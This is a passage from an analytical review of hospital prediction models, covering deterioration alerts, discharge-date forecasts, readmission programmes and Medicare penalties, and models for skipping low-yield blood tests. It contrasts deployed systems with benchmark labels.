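Across 60,893 hospital stays, 0.55% of patients in the units with the icon died, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower in the units with the icon, but the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher.

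Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first bad event, which makes their result harder to interpret. Someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there seems to count as a transfer, not a death. If the icon led to more transfers, it could have lowered the death count by more than the number of lives it saved. Counting every death before discharge, as the benchmarks do, would remove this ambiguity. The trial also excluded patients with orders not to resuscitate, who probably account for many of the deaths in a benchmark cohort.

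Smaller trials have not shown whether such alerts work. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials, with 13,716 observations, to estimate effects on death. For predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm. CONCERN appears to be missing from this estimate, probably because its trial included both ordinary wards and intensive care.

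Yin and colleagues point out that an accurate alert can fail if nobody is responsible for acting on it, or if staff have already noticed the problem. The trials they reviewed differed in how alerts reached staff and what staff were supposed to do, so an average across them is weak evidence about any particular system.

Comparing alerts that staff acted on with alerts they ignored can exaggerate the benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports arrests in 1.06% (about 15) of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert, and in 2.07% (about 31) of the others. If ten of those 31 arrests happened before anyone could respond, that alone would explain about two-thirds of the difference. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues,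 2026) describes the protocol for a randomised trial, which should avoid this problem.

### Length of stay and discharge dates

Hospitals already ask staff to predict when patients will leave. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025) checked these predictions at four Oxford hospitals. Staff had recorded a predicted discharge date for only 3.4% of planned admissions and 4.8% of emergency admissions. For emergency patients, 21% of the predictions were correct to the day and 54% were too early.

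The researchers then built a model that runs at noon every day, after most ward rounds have finished, and predicts each patient's remaining stay as one of four ranges. For emergency patients, the ranges are 0–2, 3–6, 7–14 and more than 14 days. In a comparison on past records, the model beat the staff's forecasts for emergency patients and matched them for planned admissions.

For emergency patients, the model's AUROC fell from 0.80 the day after admission to 0.65 after a week. Wei and colleagues explain that many patients still in hospital by then are waiting for social care. More blood tests would probably do little to improve forecasts for these patients, but information about available nursing home places might help.

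A forecast can also help a discharge planner without changing the benchmark label. Suppose a nursing home place takes six days to arrange. If the planner requests it on day 7, the patient leaves on day 13. If a forecast prompts the planner to request it on day 2, the patient leaves on day 8. The stay is five days shorter but is still labeled long, so researchers would need to count bed-days to measure the benefit.

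Wei and colleagues also tried a version that predicted deaths and discharges as separate outcomes within each period, similar to the competing-event approach described earlier, but it did not consistently improve accuracy.

Some systems that forecast deterioration also seem to shorten stays. For the CONCERN trial, Yin and colleagues report a corrected estimate of a 4% shorter stay (interval 1% to 7%), or about five hours of a five-day stay. At Kaiser, patients who had crossed the alert threshold left hospital at a 7% higher rate when the system was in use. Neither model predicted length of stay, so a better score on the long-stay benchmark would not have produced these gains.

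### Readmission programmes and the Medicare penalties

The Camden Coalition in New Jersey became well known for sending nurses, social workers and community health workers to patients who were often in hospital. In a randomised trial of 800 such patients, published in 2020, 62.3% of those in the programme returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of the others. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of the large reduction many people had expected.

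The trial also shows why comparisons over time can mislead. Hospital admissions fell sharply after enrolment in both groups because people had joined during an unusually bad period. Without a control group, the programme would have appeared to cause the whole fall.

A better prediction model would hardly have changed the result. The programme selected people with recent admissions and complex needs, and more than 60% of them returned to hospital, so it had already found patients at very high risk. The visits did not noticeably lower that risk. Choosing patients by expected benefit, as some clinics in Sheth's study did, might have worked better.

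Medicare's penalties gave hospitals a financial reason to reduce readmissions, whatever method they used. For the conditions first covered by the penalties, adjusted 30-day readmission rates fell from about 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Rates for other conditions also fell, from 15.3% to 13.1%. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the penalties can explain only the difference between the two declines, which is 1.5 percentage points.

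Even this improvement may be overstated. Around 2011, Medicare began accepting more diagnoses on each claim, which made patients appear sicker. Risk-adjusted readmission rates therefore fell even where just as many patients returned, which may explain around half of the apparent improvement for the targeted conditions. Hospitals could also treat returning patients in the emergency department or keep them under observation, neither of which counts as a readmission.

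Deaths in the month after discharge rose among patients with heart failure during the same period. Researchers disagree about whether the penalties caused the rise. Some hospitals may have avoided readmitting patients who needed hospital care, but the rise began before the penalties, and hospitals may have been admitting sicker patients than before.

A benchmark that measures only readmission cannot detect this kind of harm. Escobar and his co-authors used a better outcome: whether the patient was alive, out of hospital and not readmitted 30 days after the alert. With the alert system, 66.3% of patients met this standard, compared with 62.5% without it. Benchmark designers could use the same label if their database records deaths after discharge.

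### Which blood tests can staff skip?

Benchmark models predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. In a hospital, it is often more useful to know whether the result is so predictable that nobody needs to repeat the test. Xu, Hom and colleagues (2019) found in *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* that 47% of basic blood chemistry panels at Stanford were repeats within 24 hours. Unneeded tests cost money and disturb patients' sleep. Drawing too much blood can also cause anaemia, one of the conditions that benchmark models predict.

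Xu and colleagues trained models to predict whether a laboratory result would be normal, using only information from before the test was ordered. Earlier models had predicted one result from others in the same set of tests, which Xu and colleagues considered too late to change what doctors do. EHRSHOT's laboratory predictions also come too late to change what doctors do.

Predicting normal results instead of abnormal ones does not change a model's AUROC. The ranking is the same, only upside down. But the useful patients are now those at the lowest risk, and the AUROC does not reveal how many tests a hospital could safely skip. These are results for four tests that doctors ordered on their own, with the models set to be right about 95% of the time when they predicted a normal result:

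| Test | AUROC | Results predicted normal | Share of those that were normal | Share of all results that were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 0.76 | 39% | 91% | 74% |
| Potassium | 0.81 | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| Prothrombin time (clotting) | 0.89 | 1% | 85% | 20% |
| Sodium | 0.92 | 16% | 93% | 43% |

The model would spare only 16% of sodium tests, although its AUROC is highest for sodium, and 39% of magnesium tests, where its AUROC is lowest. When it predicted a normal potassium result, it was right 92% of the time, only slightly better than assuming that every result would be normal. If doctors had skipped every potassium test that it predicted to be normal, they would have missed about seven abnormal results for every 100 potassium tests ordered.

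#### Stanford's SmartAlert trial

Stanford later tested whether such forecasts could change what doctors order, in a randomised pilot of 9,270 admissions in eight units at two hospitals (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025, *SmartAlert*). When the system predicts that repeated blood counts will stay stable, it suggests that the doctor stop ordering them. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the control group, a 15% reduction. Liang and colleagues found no harm in the safety outcomes they tracked.

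The alerts reduced testing even though the model was not especially accurate. In early use, it identified 77% of stable counts but only 44% of unstable ones, and its predictions of a stable count were right 87% of the time. These figures imply that about 83% of all counts were stable, so those predictions were only slightly more reliable than assuming that every count would be stable. Much of the reduction may have come from reminding doctors at the right moment that they could stop testing.

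A model that predicts change would be much better for deciding whether to repeat a test than one that predicts abnormal values, because a stable result can still be abnormal. If a woman's haemoglobin was 84 g/L yesterday and is 85 today, EHRSHOT counts today's result as abnormal, but her doctor has learned almost nothing new from it. If another woman's haemoglobin falls from 138 to 124, EHRSHOT counts the result as normal, although she may be bleeding.

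Simple rules can also reduce testing. *Initiative to reduce unnecessary routine daily testing of complete blood counts* (Cho, Israilov and colleagues) describes an alert at 11 New York hospitals that prompted doctors to cancel a blood count if the last two within 72 hours had normal white cells and platelets. At Massachusetts General Hospital, an alert about unnecessary or wrongly chosen orders cut one type of blood count by 32% (Carpenter, 2025). That reduction is not directly comparable with Stanford's because the hospitals targeted different orders and measured the effect differently. A trial comparing SmartAlert with the New York rule would show whether the model has any added benefit.

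Alerts for dangerously low glucose or high potassium would predict abnormal results, as the benchmark task does. However well the model ranks patients by risk, these alerts would have to reach a clinician before the next relevant dose is given. A low-glucose alert at midnight comes too late to change the evening's insulin, though a doctor could still reduce the morning dose.

### How deployed forecasts differ from benchmark labels

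| System | What it predicts | Window | Who acted on it | Closest benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brajer and colleagues | Death before discharge | Rest of the stay | Nobody | Death in hospital, almost the same |
| Manz and colleagues | Death anywhere | 180 days | Cancer clinicians | Death in hospital, but with a much longer window |
| Escobar | Death on the ward or unplanned intensive care | 12 hours, updated hourly | Remote and rapid response nurses | Death in hospital or intensive care transfer |
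| Rossetti and colleagues | Any of several signs of deterioration, including death | 24 hours, updated hourly | The patient's doctors and nurses | Death in hospital or intensive care transfer |
| Wei and colleagues | Remaining length of stay | From noon each day | Nobody | Long stay, but with four ranges and daily updates |
| Liang and colleagues | A stable blood count | Repeat tests | Doctors ordering tests | Low haemoglobin or platelets, but predicting stability |

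The Duke model of death before discharge and the Oxford model of remaining stay match the benchmark labels most closely, but staff did not act on either model's predictions in those studies. The systems that changed care used time windows and outcomes that suited a particular action. A newer Duke model also has a short window. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, it has been in use since May 2025, receives new data every 20 minutes and predicts deterioration within 12 hours for patients on intermediate care units.

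None of these studies tested whether a more accurate model would have helped patients more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to one of two models while keeping the number of alerts and the response team the same. Kaiser's arrangement would suit such a trial because the remote nurses could handle alerts from both models without knowing which one had raised them.
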